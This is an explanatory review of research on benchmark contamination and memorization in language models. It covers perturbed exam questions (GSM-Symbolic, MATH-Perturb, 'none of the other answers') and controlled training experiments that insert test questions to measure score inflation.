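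Adding answer options can introduce new clues to the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. On held-out questions, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 25% and 10%. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is a perfect score, these results are 19 and 34. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, and the trained model may have learned to recognize their style.

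*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) used the same scale for models without special training. MMLU-Pro was harder than MMLU for most of them when they were given only the options. But reasoning models gained more from the options on MMLU-Pro than other models did on MMLU.

Tests on people show how far scores can be expected to fall when questions have more options. In *Decreasing the options’ number in multiple choice questions*, final-year medical students averaged 75% with three options and 70% with five. The difference was not significant, and fewer lucky guesses could explain it. If a model's score falls much further than fewer lucky guesses would explain, and people's scores do not, its earlier score probably depended on wrong options that were easy to rule out.

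### "None of the other answers"

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) proposed replacing the correct answer to a multiple-choice question with "none of the other answers" to separate reasoning from memorization. For example, a model may choose the correct answer "heat" because the word often appears near "radiator". Replacing "heat" removes that association, so the model has to reject the remaining options. They applied this change to MMLU and to a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public.

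On the English MMLU, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40% and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 66% to 9%. On average, models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The private exam should have little contamination, so most of the loss must have another cause. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger loss on MMLU as a sign of contamination, but the two exams also differ in subjects and difficulty, which could explain why the losses differ.

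The researchers also expected larger losses in each exam's original language, because models were more likely to have seen that version. They report finding this, but their average losses were slightly larger in translation for both exams, at 58.4% against 56.9% for MMLU and 50.2% against 49.8% for the private exam.

GPT-3.5 Turbo's 9% is far below the 25% that guessing would give, so the model must have been avoiding the new option. Exam writers often include "none of the above" as a wrong answer, and a model can learn that it is seldom right. The test may therefore measure this bias as well as knowledge. The researchers did not ask the models to reason step by step, which might have raised their scores.

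#### The medical study

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 MedQA questions and replaced each right answer with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked the altered questions and confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. The researchers then had six models answer both versions of those 68 questions, with prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

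All six models did worse on the altered version. The article's text and results table give the same drops for three models but differ on which of the other three models had which drop. The drops below are in percentage points.

| Model | Drop according to the text | Drop according to the results table |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.8 | 26.5 |
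| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.8 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.2 | 38.2 |

DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 right answers to 57, o3-mini from 65 to 54 and Llama 3.3 70B from 55 to 29. The other three models fell from 60 to 42, from 63 to 40 and from 58 to 33, but it is uncertain which model had which result.

The larger drops are far too big to be explained by chance, but DeepSeek-R1's is borderline. Its net loss of six questions is significant under the exact McNemar test only if the model lost six correct answers and gained none. The published confidence intervals also seem to come from a different set of questions, because all their limits are multiples of 1/74 instead of 1/68.

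Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. They conclude that the drops suggest pattern matching and that such models should not work without human oversight. But the task did change, because medical exams often ask for the best of several options, and a doctor can pick the best one without deciding whether all the others are wrong. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* advises against "none of the above" in such questions for this reason.

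Even the radiator question has this problem. Radiators give off infrared radiation, which physicists often count as a form of light. "Heat" is clearly the best of the original options, but once it is removed, "light" is not clearly wrong. The clinician's check should have removed most such cases, though it relied on one person's judgement.

#### How people would do

People also find questions with a "none of the above" option harder. *Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* describes a study of 20 college tests in which they were slightly more difficult than other questions. That study does not show how far doctors' scores would fall on the altered MedQA questions, where "none of the above" is always the right answer, and Bedi and colleagues had no human control group.

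Testing doctors on both formats would have allowed the researchers to subtract the human drop from each model's. If doctors lost 10 points, for example, 28 points of Llama's 38-point drop would remain unexplained, while DeepSeek-R1's score would have fallen no more than the doctors' did. The subtraction assumes that other difficulties of the new format, such as understanding the unusual option, affect people and models equally.

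Raman and colleagues dealt with the models' habits in another way. In four-option tests, they put a new option in place of the right answer in a quarter of the questions and in place of a wrong answer in the rest. The new option was therefore right no more often than any other, and a model could not score well by choosing it every time. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose it 58% of the time when it was right and only 6% of the time when it was wrong. The model could therefore use the option sensibly, but it often picked a wrong answer when the new option was right.

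### Free answers

Removing the answer options also removes any clues they contain. Raman and colleagues compared 27 models with and without options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options before reasoning, which is more than guessing would add.

A model may score higher when it sees the answer options because it works out an answer and then picks the nearest option. But this explained only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them. Some of the difference may come from marking, because the program that graded free answers could reject a nearly correct number for having too many digits. Raman and colleagues recommend letting a model finish its reasoning before it sees the options, although a reasoning model may then start reasoning again.

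Marking is harder when the answer is in words. For the radiator question, a program that looks for "heat" would reject "thermal energy". Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the free-text answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. *From Small to Large* (2026) uses this approach for medical exams.

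Chandak and colleagues checked the method by having people mark free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models that were given a reference answer agreed with the human markers about as well as the markers agreed with each other. Models that judged answers without a reference did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers.

On competition mathematics problems, answer matching scored 0.97 for agreement with a reliable marking program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Multiple-choice results scored 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it could not solve without the options. But this comparison takes free answers as the standard. It shows that the two formats measure different things, and the free format is closer to how people normally use a chatbot.

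On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the answer options were removed, and the best of the models tested in 2025 scored about 60%. The rankings of several models also changed, and some of the smaller GPT and Claude models moved up.

However, many questions can't be answered without their options. "Which of these metals is the densest?" has no answer without the list. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of their questions for being too vague or having several right answers, and the remaining questions were more often about science and mathematics. Published multiple-choice and free-answer scores can therefore differ partly because the questions differ, unless the evaluator uses the same questions for both formats. The researchers also did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher, for instance by giving several answers at once.

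A large drop in any of these formats is not in itself evidence of contamination. On the Polish medical exams, for example, the best model did much worse in a new format, although contamination seemed limited. Comparing a model's answers to the same question in several formats can narrow down the cause. If it writes "heat" without options but picks "light" when the correct option is "none of the other answers", the error comes from the unusual option rather than a gap in scientific knowledge. If it picks "heat" from the original list but writes "electricity" without one, its right answer depended on the list.

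## Changing the numbers, wording and premises of exam questions

Evaluators can also keep the answer format and edit the question. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem from the MATH benchmark that can illustrate the main kinds of edit. Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and ten groups of three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12.

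The edits below start with the one that changes the solution least:

- **New wording.** Ten guests share a circular table and the host draws three names from a hat. How likely is it that the three sit side by side? The answer is still 1/12.
- **New numbers.** Twelve people sit at the table. The method is the same, but the answer is now 3/55.
- **An irrelevant fact.** Four of the ten people wear glasses. The answer is still 1/12, but the solver has to recognize that the glasses don't matter.
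- **A new condition.** The three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The answer is now 1/36, because only two of the six possible speaking orders put the middle person second.

A model that has memorized only the answer will fail on both the new numbers and the new condition, while one that has memorized the method will fail only on the new condition. But the edits that make memory least useful also tend to make the question harder, so a lower score is more difficult to interpret.

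### New wording

Paraphrasing a question tests only whether a model depends on the exact wording. A model that recognizes the reworded problem can still give a memorized answer. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues rewrote programming problems, which removed the drop in scores on problems published after the training cutoff. They note that earlier studies consistently found lower scores on rephrased questions. Lower scores suggest that a model memorized the wording only if the paraphrase is as clear as the original.

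In *Putnam-AXIOM*, Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) tested changes of this kind on much harder problems. They collected 522 problems from the Putnam competition, a yearly mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, and wrote variations of 100 of them. In 63 variations, they renamed the variables and rephrased the text, which left the answer the same. In the other 37, they also changed the constants.

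OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 41.9% on the original problems and 19.6 percentage points lower on the variations. The other 18 models also scored lower on the variations, and for ten of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. Harder numbers probably do not explain all of o1-preview's drop. If it had solved 42% of the 37 problems with changed constants and then failed every one of their variations, its score would have fallen by only about 16 points. The rest of the drop would have to come from problems whose mathematics had not changed.

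Gulati and colleagues had already modified 221 of the 522 problems in the "original" set, adding a last step so that each had a single answer that a program could check. For example, solvers of a 2016 problem had to find which whole numbers have a certain property, and in the modified version they have to give the sum of the first k such numbers. A model could not solve these modified problems by repeating a published final answer, but memory of the published solution would still help.

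### New numbers

To produce many versions of a question, researchers turn it into a template, which consists of a text with blanks, rules for filling them and a formula for the answer. In the seating problem, the blank is the number of people, n. There are n groups of three neighbours and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 ways to choose three people, so the answer is

6/((n − 1)(n − 2))

A program picks n, the number of people at the table, then writes the question and computes the answer. The value of n must be at least 5, because at a table of four any three people are neighbours. For n = 12, the answer is 6/110, or 3/55.

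#### Functional MATH

In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) examined 2,060 of the 5,000 MATH test questions in this way, choosing those that at least one of their models could solve. They generated three new versions of each question and gave a model credit only if it solved the original and all three. GPT-4's score fell from 26.0% to 10.8%, a relative loss of 58%, and the other models had relative losses of up to 80%.

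As with the shuffled MMLU questions, requiring more than one right answer lowers the score even without memorization. A model with a 75% chance of solving any version would score 75% on the originals but get all four versions right only 32% of the time, also a relative loss of 58%. However, such random errors would cause a loss of only 25% with one new version, and Srivastava and colleagues found that one new version already gave nearly the full loss. The models therefore seem to have failed consistently on certain questions.

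Some of these questions had become much harder. One original question asks for the probability that the product of two spinners is a two-digit even number. The template can generate questions about products of up to ten digits. Its code can also list more than four labels for a spinner that the text describes as having four sections. GPT-4 replied that it had no solution to any of the three new versions. Srivastava and colleagues concluded that its right answer to the original had been spurious, but flaws in the template may explain the failures instead.

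The researchers also did not ask the models for step-by-step working, and large numbers are especially difficult without it. They acknowledge that better prompts would probably shrink the gaps. The results are best read as showing how models from 2023 did with short answers.

#### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known test of this type is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They gave these 5,000 questions to 25 models, using a prompt with eight solved examples. They also made a second set in which each question contains an irrelevant fact. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

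| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | Irrelevant fact added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names made little difference to most models' average scores, but changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that GSM8K questions had leaked into the training data, and argue that the models try to reproduce solution steps from their training instead of reasoning logically. But GPT-4o and o1-mini, which were among the strongest models in 2024, showed no clear drop when the numbers changed.

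### Whether the GSM-Symbolic drop was real

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) is a statistical reanalysis that found no significant difference between scores on the original questions and on the versions with new names and numbers for 21 of the 25 models. Three models did significantly worse on the new versions and one did significantly better. Comparing seven largely unrelated models as a group gave weak evidence of an overall decline, with a p-value of 0.047 or 0.078 depending on which model represented each family.

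Two of the four significant differences may be due to errors in the published scores. Gemma 7B's score appeared to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, and Llama 3 8B's to rise from 61.0% to 74.6%. In both cases, the second score and its standard deviation are identical to those of the model's instruction-tuned version, which suggests that someone copied them.

Ivanova and colleagues had only the published averages, so they had to compare the two sets of questions as if they were unrelated. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models and compared each original question with its own 50 variants. With this more sensitive analysis, they found significant drops in eight models, but not in Gemma 7B. If no model's score had really dropped, a test at the 5% level would flag about one model in 20. With only 100 original questions, though,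 they could have missed drops of a few points in the other 12 models.

#### Harder arithmetic

The new questions contain larger numbers. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question is about 62 toys, but the new versions always have at least 100. From separate addition tests, Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would do all three sums in this template correctly 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. However, the estimate covers only one template and may be too pessimistic, since Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% overall on the original questions.

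Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the calculations in Gemma 2 9B Instruct's solutions. The model got 98.9% of them right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. With four calculations per problem, this difference would lower the score by a little over 2 points, but the score fell by 7.9, so arithmetic errors explain at most part of the drop.

Długosz and colleagues found that the drop was no longer significant for four of their eight models once they took the size of the numbers into account. They also had the models write short programs that did the arithmetic for them. Phi-2's drop persisted when the researchers reworded the solved examples in the prompt but disappeared when the model wrote programs, which suggests that arithmetic errors caused it. The researchers found no explanation except learned patterns for the drops in Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, a mathematics model from Mistral. All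 the models in this reanalysis dated from 2024 or earlier and had at most 30 billion parameters.

#### Variation between versions of one question

Mirzadeh and colleagues also saw the variation in scores across the 50 sets of new questions as a sign of weak reasoning. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although each set used the same 100 templates. Ivanova and colleagues reply that sampling error alone would produce differences of this size.

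If Gemma 2 9B Instruct had the same 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard error formula would give a standard deviation across sets of √(0.791 × 0.209/100), or about 4.1 points. The standard deviation would be zero, as Mirzadeh and colleagues expect of a true reasoner, if the model always solved some templates and never solved the others. The actual figure was 3.0 points, between these two cases. About half of the variance in the model's marks came from differences between templates, and half from differences between versions of the same template.

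The variation across whole sets does not show whether a model had memorized the originals. For that, evaluators need to compare each original with its own variants. Suppose a model solves an original question:

- If it also solves 49 of the 50 variants, it has a method that works.
- If it solves 30 of the 50, it is unreliable, and its success on the original could be luck.
- If it solves only two of the 50, it may have memorized the original, provided that the variants are no harder.

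A model could get one original question right and its variants wrong by coincidence. If this happened on many questions, and the reverse on few, it would be good evidence of memorization. Evaluators should also run each version several times if the model's answers vary at random, and check whether the model fails mainly on the versions with the largest numbers.

### Adding an irrelevant fact

The largest drops in accuracy in GSM-Symbolic came from adding irrelevant facts to the questions, and Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that these drops were significant for all 25 models. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

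Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that models turn statements into calculations without understanding them. Alternatively, the added fact may make the question ambiguous. Word problems rarely mention a number for no reason, so a solver may reasonably assume that the small kiwis don't count.

Some of the errors are hard to blame on ambiguity. One question gives the current prices of school supplies and asks how much Liam should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". Last year's prices don't affect the correct total of $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

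Mirzadeh and colleagues also put eight solved versions of the same question, without the irrelevant fact, into the prompt. This barely helped some models, including Llama 3 8B. The researchers see this as a sign of a deeper problem with reasoning, but Ivanova and colleagues point out that it could equally suggest that the models are bad at matching patterns, since the prompt contained eight examples of the right pattern.

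#### A rerun in 2026

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions that contained irrelevant facts, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, which left 945 usable questions. On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then checked whether each of the 945 added facts was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On the questions with those 117 facts, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 36% of the facts, and the drops on that larger set were also indistinguishable from zero.

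This is good evidence that current models do not always fail when a question contains an extra number. It is weaker evidence that ambiguity caused the whole drop, because the filter may have removed fair questions with misleading details along with the faulty ones. For instance, it excluded the statement that an item was on sale for €12 "last month", which most people would ignore when working out today's cost. A language model may also tend to call a fact ambiguous when that fact would mislead other language models, and the remaining questions would then be easy for them.

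Human scores would help settle this. The models' answer of 185 to the kiwi question is a mistake if nearly everyone answers 190, but the question is faulty if many people also answer 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that people would rarely make mistakes on such simple problems, but neither they nor the researchers who altered the medical questions had a human control group.

### An edit that defeats the old method

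For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had 12 doctoral students write two edited versions of each. A simple edit changes the answer but not the method. A hard edit changes about as little of the text, but the original method no longer works. A second student checked each answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the 18 models tested.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
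|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The simple edits gave clear evidence of memorization in some models because Huang and colleagues edited problems from both MATH's training set (164 problems) and its test set (115). After a simple edit, MetaMath's accuracy fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on the training problems but rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%, on the test problems. If the edits had made the problems harder, scores should have fallen on both sets, although MetaMath's score on the test problems had little room to fall. Llama 3.1 8B had more room and showed the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training problems and rising from 24.4% to 26.1% on the test problems.

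The drops after hard edits are more difficult to interpret. Huang and colleagues deliberately made these problems harder, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial, so even a model that had memorized nothing should do worse. They looked for signs of memorization in the models' wrong answers.

#### Errors that repeat the original answer

The round-table problem with a speaking order is one of the hard edits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered it correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In three of the other 10, it ignored the order and gave 1/12, the answer to the original problem.

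Across all the hard edits, 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors matched the original answer, as did 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 61. For most other models, the share was below 10%. Even if memorization caused all nine of o1-mini's matching errors, they would account for only about 3 points of its 16-point drop.

A model can also apply the old method and reach a different wrong answer, so this count may miss some cases. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorized methods or assumptions. In one such case, the original problem was to find all solutions, and the edited one was to find only the smallest. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation but listed both solutions. These percentages are rough because each is based on only 20 errors, and they depend on the researchers' judgement of what caused each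 error.

A model could give the original answer without having seen the original problem, because anyone who overlooks the speaking order will answer 1/12. Evaluators could estimate how often careless reading causes this by writing new problems, keeping them private and editing them in the same way. If models gave the original version's answer just as often on these as on the MATH problems, careless reading would be the better explanation.

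Mistakes in a published answer key can provide similar evidence. Srivastava and colleagues report that MATH gives 1 as the only solution of √(3x + 6) = x + 2, although −2 is also a solution. Some models' answers matched faulty keys like this one. But a model could have missed the second solution to this equation without having seen the key. A match is stronger evidence if a solver would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

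### Why a variant can miss contamination

A model that has memorized a solution can use the same method on a variant if the method still works. For example, the formula for the round-table problem gives the right answer for both 12 people and 50. A model that learned the formula from a leaked solution will score as well on the new numbers as on the original, so the robustness gap will be zero.

Huang and colleagues found that knowing the solution to an original problem can also raise a model's score on edited versions. Before each edited problem, they included in the prompt either the original problem with its solution or a random solved problem from the same category. On the simple edits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.2% with the original solution and 62.4% with the random one, a difference of 20.8 points. For GPT-4o, the difference was 14.0 points. The effect of contamination is probably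 smaller than these differences, because a model can use a solution in the prompt more easily than one from training.

On the hard edits, the original solution helped less and sometimes seemed to mislead. With that solution as an example, o1-mini solved 24 problems that it had missed without any example, but missed 24 that it had solved. Some of these changes may be random, since any new prompt can change a model's answers. o1-mini scored 78.5% with the original solution and 76.0% with a random example, so there is no sign that the original solution did more harm than good overall.

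## Training experiments that add test questions on purpose

Few developers publish their training data, so the methods described so far have to infer what it contains. Researchers can instead train their own models on text that includes test questions and measure how much this raises the scores. They compare the scores either with those on similar questions they left out or with those of a model trained without the added questions.

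### Copies of MATH in the pretraining text

For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (also known as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on educational web pages mixed with copies of the MATH test set. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, including its worked solutions. The researchers varied the number of copies from 0 to 3,162 and the model size from 34 million to 344 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget according to the Chinchilla scaling rule. The copies replaced ordinary text, so adding them did not change the total amount of training.

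Models trained on up to ten copies of the test questions scored about as low as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to nearly the maximum. A hundred copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and about 20% of the smallest's, far more than an accidental leak would probably add.

The models had memorized the text without learning any mathematics they could use on other problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell to almost zero at every level of contamination they report.

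#### The effect of a single copy

One copy did not raise accuracy, but it did lower the loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the reference solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the loss L of models trained with different amounts of computing C:

L = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches E, the lowest level that more computing could reach. E was 3.594 for models trained without any copies, and almost all the models trained with one copy had a lower loss than that. If the curve is right, no amount of extra computing on clean text could match the effect of one copy.

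That conclusion depends on extending a curve fitted to five small models. A loss of 3.594 means a model is as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 36 equally likely ones. Much larger models now solve most MATH problems and are presumably far less uncertain, so the true limit is probably much lower.

#### Further training

The copies had less effect when models trained on more new text. Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models on up to 16 times as much text, which lowered the loss on MATH for models trained with few or no copies but raised it for those trained with many. The switch from lower to higher loss came at 32 copies for the 34-million-parameter model and at a single copy for the 93-million-parameter one.

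They also trained finished models further on MATH's separate set of practice problems. Loss on the test problems fell for models that had seen fewer than ten copies of them and rose for models that had seen more. On test problems with changed numbers, this training lowered the loss in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models therefore seem to have learned something general while forgetting the memorized solutions. A test score that falls after relevant practice may indicate earlier contamination.

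#### Long solutions and random sampling

A model that recites a solution has to get a long series of tokens right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce a 100-token solution 37% of the time but a 400-token one only 2% of the time. In practice, models often become more certain as a memorized solution goes on. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token t as E + A·t^(−α), with values of E, A and α fitted separately for each model:

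- If E is clearly above zero, the chance of a full recitation shrinks exponentially with length.
- If E is near zero and α is at most 1, the chance shrinks more slowly but still approaches zero.
- If E is near zero and α is above 1, certainty grows so fast that the model can recite solutions of any length.

Recitation also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, but those of models trained on ten copies or fewer by a factor of only about 2. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest using high temperatures to expose memorization. However, none of their models could solve MATH problems without memorization, so the experiment does not show that scores based on real ability would hold up at high temperatures.

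### How models forget test questions

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues showed in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) that the effect of contamination can disappear during training. They mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks into the training text, repeated some more often than others, and left out 10,000. The table shows accuracy in percent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

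| Parameters | Never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four repetitions raised scores here, while ten copies of MATH did not. This is probably because a model can get a multiple-choice question right by giving the correct option a slightly higher probability than the others, but has to write a whole solution to a MATH problem.

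Training on more text reduced the effect. The smallest model scored 18 points higher on questions it had seen 12 times than on unseen ones after training on twice the Chinchilla amount of text, but it had no clear advantage after 15 times that amount. In another run, the researchers added the questions only during an early stage. After further training on five times the Chinchilla amount of new text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. When the further training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained.

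Bordt and colleagues repeated the test on a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-7B. Showing it each question four times raised its average accuracy by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a routine step that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every update. The share of an early update that is still directly present at the end is the product of all the later shrinkage factors:

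(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γₙλ)

Here λ is the strength of the decay and γ is the learning rate, or step size, at each update. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this product shrank. Bordt and colleagues applied the product to published training settings and estimated that Llama 3 405B, a large model from Meta, had forgotten the first 10% of its training data. This estimate is rough because early data also influence later updates, and it does not show that the model forgot test questions in the other 90%.

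Later work confirmed the main pattern in larger models. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, with the same test questions added at random. The models memorized less when there was more surrounding text. In the smaller models, questions added only in the first quarter of training had no effect by the end, while those added in the last quarter had the strongest effect. But a single exposure raised accuracy on three benchmarks in models trained on 100 billion tokens.

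### LeakScale

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of exposure by testing every question on two models, only one of which had seen the answer. This avoids the risk that the seen questions happen to be easier than the unseen ones.

Singh created 2,048 small programming tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. Each task has one missing value and four candidates for it. A private list links the task's code name to the right value, which nobody can work out from the task. A program inserts the model's choice and runs the completed code on hidden data. Singh kept only tasks for which exactly one candidate always gave the right result.

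For each model and language, Singh trained two adapters, small sets of additional parameters that change how an existing model behaves. Adapter A learned the values for half of the tasks and adapter B those for the other half. Both also received the same general training material. The effect of exposure is the average, over all tasks, of this difference:

accuracy with the adapter that saw the value − accuracy with the adapter that did not

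Singh tested two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, collecting 16 answers for each task with each adapter. The accuracies below are in percent and the effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the original tasks.

| Model and language | Not exposed | Exposed | Effect | Effect after rewording | Effect after renaming data fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 (2.8 to 3.7) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
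| Mistral, Python | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 (5.7 to 8.7) | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 (9.9 to 11.5) | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma, Python | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 (3.0 to 5.6) | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All the effects are clearly above zero, so exposure caused the higher scores. The size of the effects is harder to apply to ordinary exams, because without exposure these models could only guess and so scored 25%. On a real exam, they could already solve some questions, so exposure could raise their scores by less.

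The effects also depend on the settings Singh chose. The adapters ran at a scale of 0.28 to 0.44, which limits how strongly they change the model, and the temperature was 1.8 for Gemma on SQL but 0.7 elsewhere. Because these settings differed, the table does not show which model or language is more vulnerable to contamination. Singh also trained only one adapter for each half of the tasks, so the intervals do not include variation between training runs.

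Exposure raised Gemma's SQL score by almost as much on the reworded tasks as on the originals, so a reworded test would not reveal this contamination. The effect probably survived rewording because the task's code name stayed the same, and a model that had learned which value belonged to the name could still use it.

### Paraphrased test questions in the training data

Developers usually check their training data for test questions by searching for identical text. OpenAI looked for 13 matching words in a row for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) showed how easily test questions can get past such filters. The researchers had a language model reword each question until a matching program no longer detected it. For example, the model changed "lay 16 eggs per day"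 to "produce 16 eggs each day" in a question about ducks.

After training on the reworded questions, Llama 2 13B's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on the original MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K. Training on Chinese translations of the full MMLU questions gave a score of 80.9%. These gains show how much deliberate cheating could raise scores. For MMLU, the model went through the reworded test 16 times immediately before it was evaluated, which is much more exposure than an accidental leak would give.

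Later experiments show that training on paraphrases does not always help a model answer the original questions. Wei and colleagues put paraphrased MMLU questions into the pretraining text, and their models failed to answer the originals. Yang and colleagues used a larger model that had already finished pretraining, and they concentrated its exposure to the paraphrases at the end of training. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

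*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tested whether the score gap between original and paraphrased questions can reveal known amounts of contamination. The researchers subtracted the gap of the clean Llama 2 base model from that of each contaminated version. Versions trained on the test set had an average remaining gap of 18.7 points. The method flagged 62% to 86% of models in the contaminated groups and none of those trained only on the benchmark's legitimate practice questions. The method would work poorly for exposure like that in LeakScale, where the benefit carries over to the paraphrases.

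#### Gains on questions that were never copied

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the open model Olmo 3 for examples that teach the solution to a test question in different words. They found such examples for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of the problems in a Codeforces test set. All the usual filters combined removed only 0.6% of the MBPP examples and 10.9% of the Codeforces ones. Some overlap is hard to avoid, though. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard programming exercise.

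The researchers then trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. The 10,000 training examples included four versions of each of these questions, a rate chosen based on the MBPP results. After ten passes through the examples, the models scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than models trained without the reworded questions. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, which had no reworded versions in the training examples.

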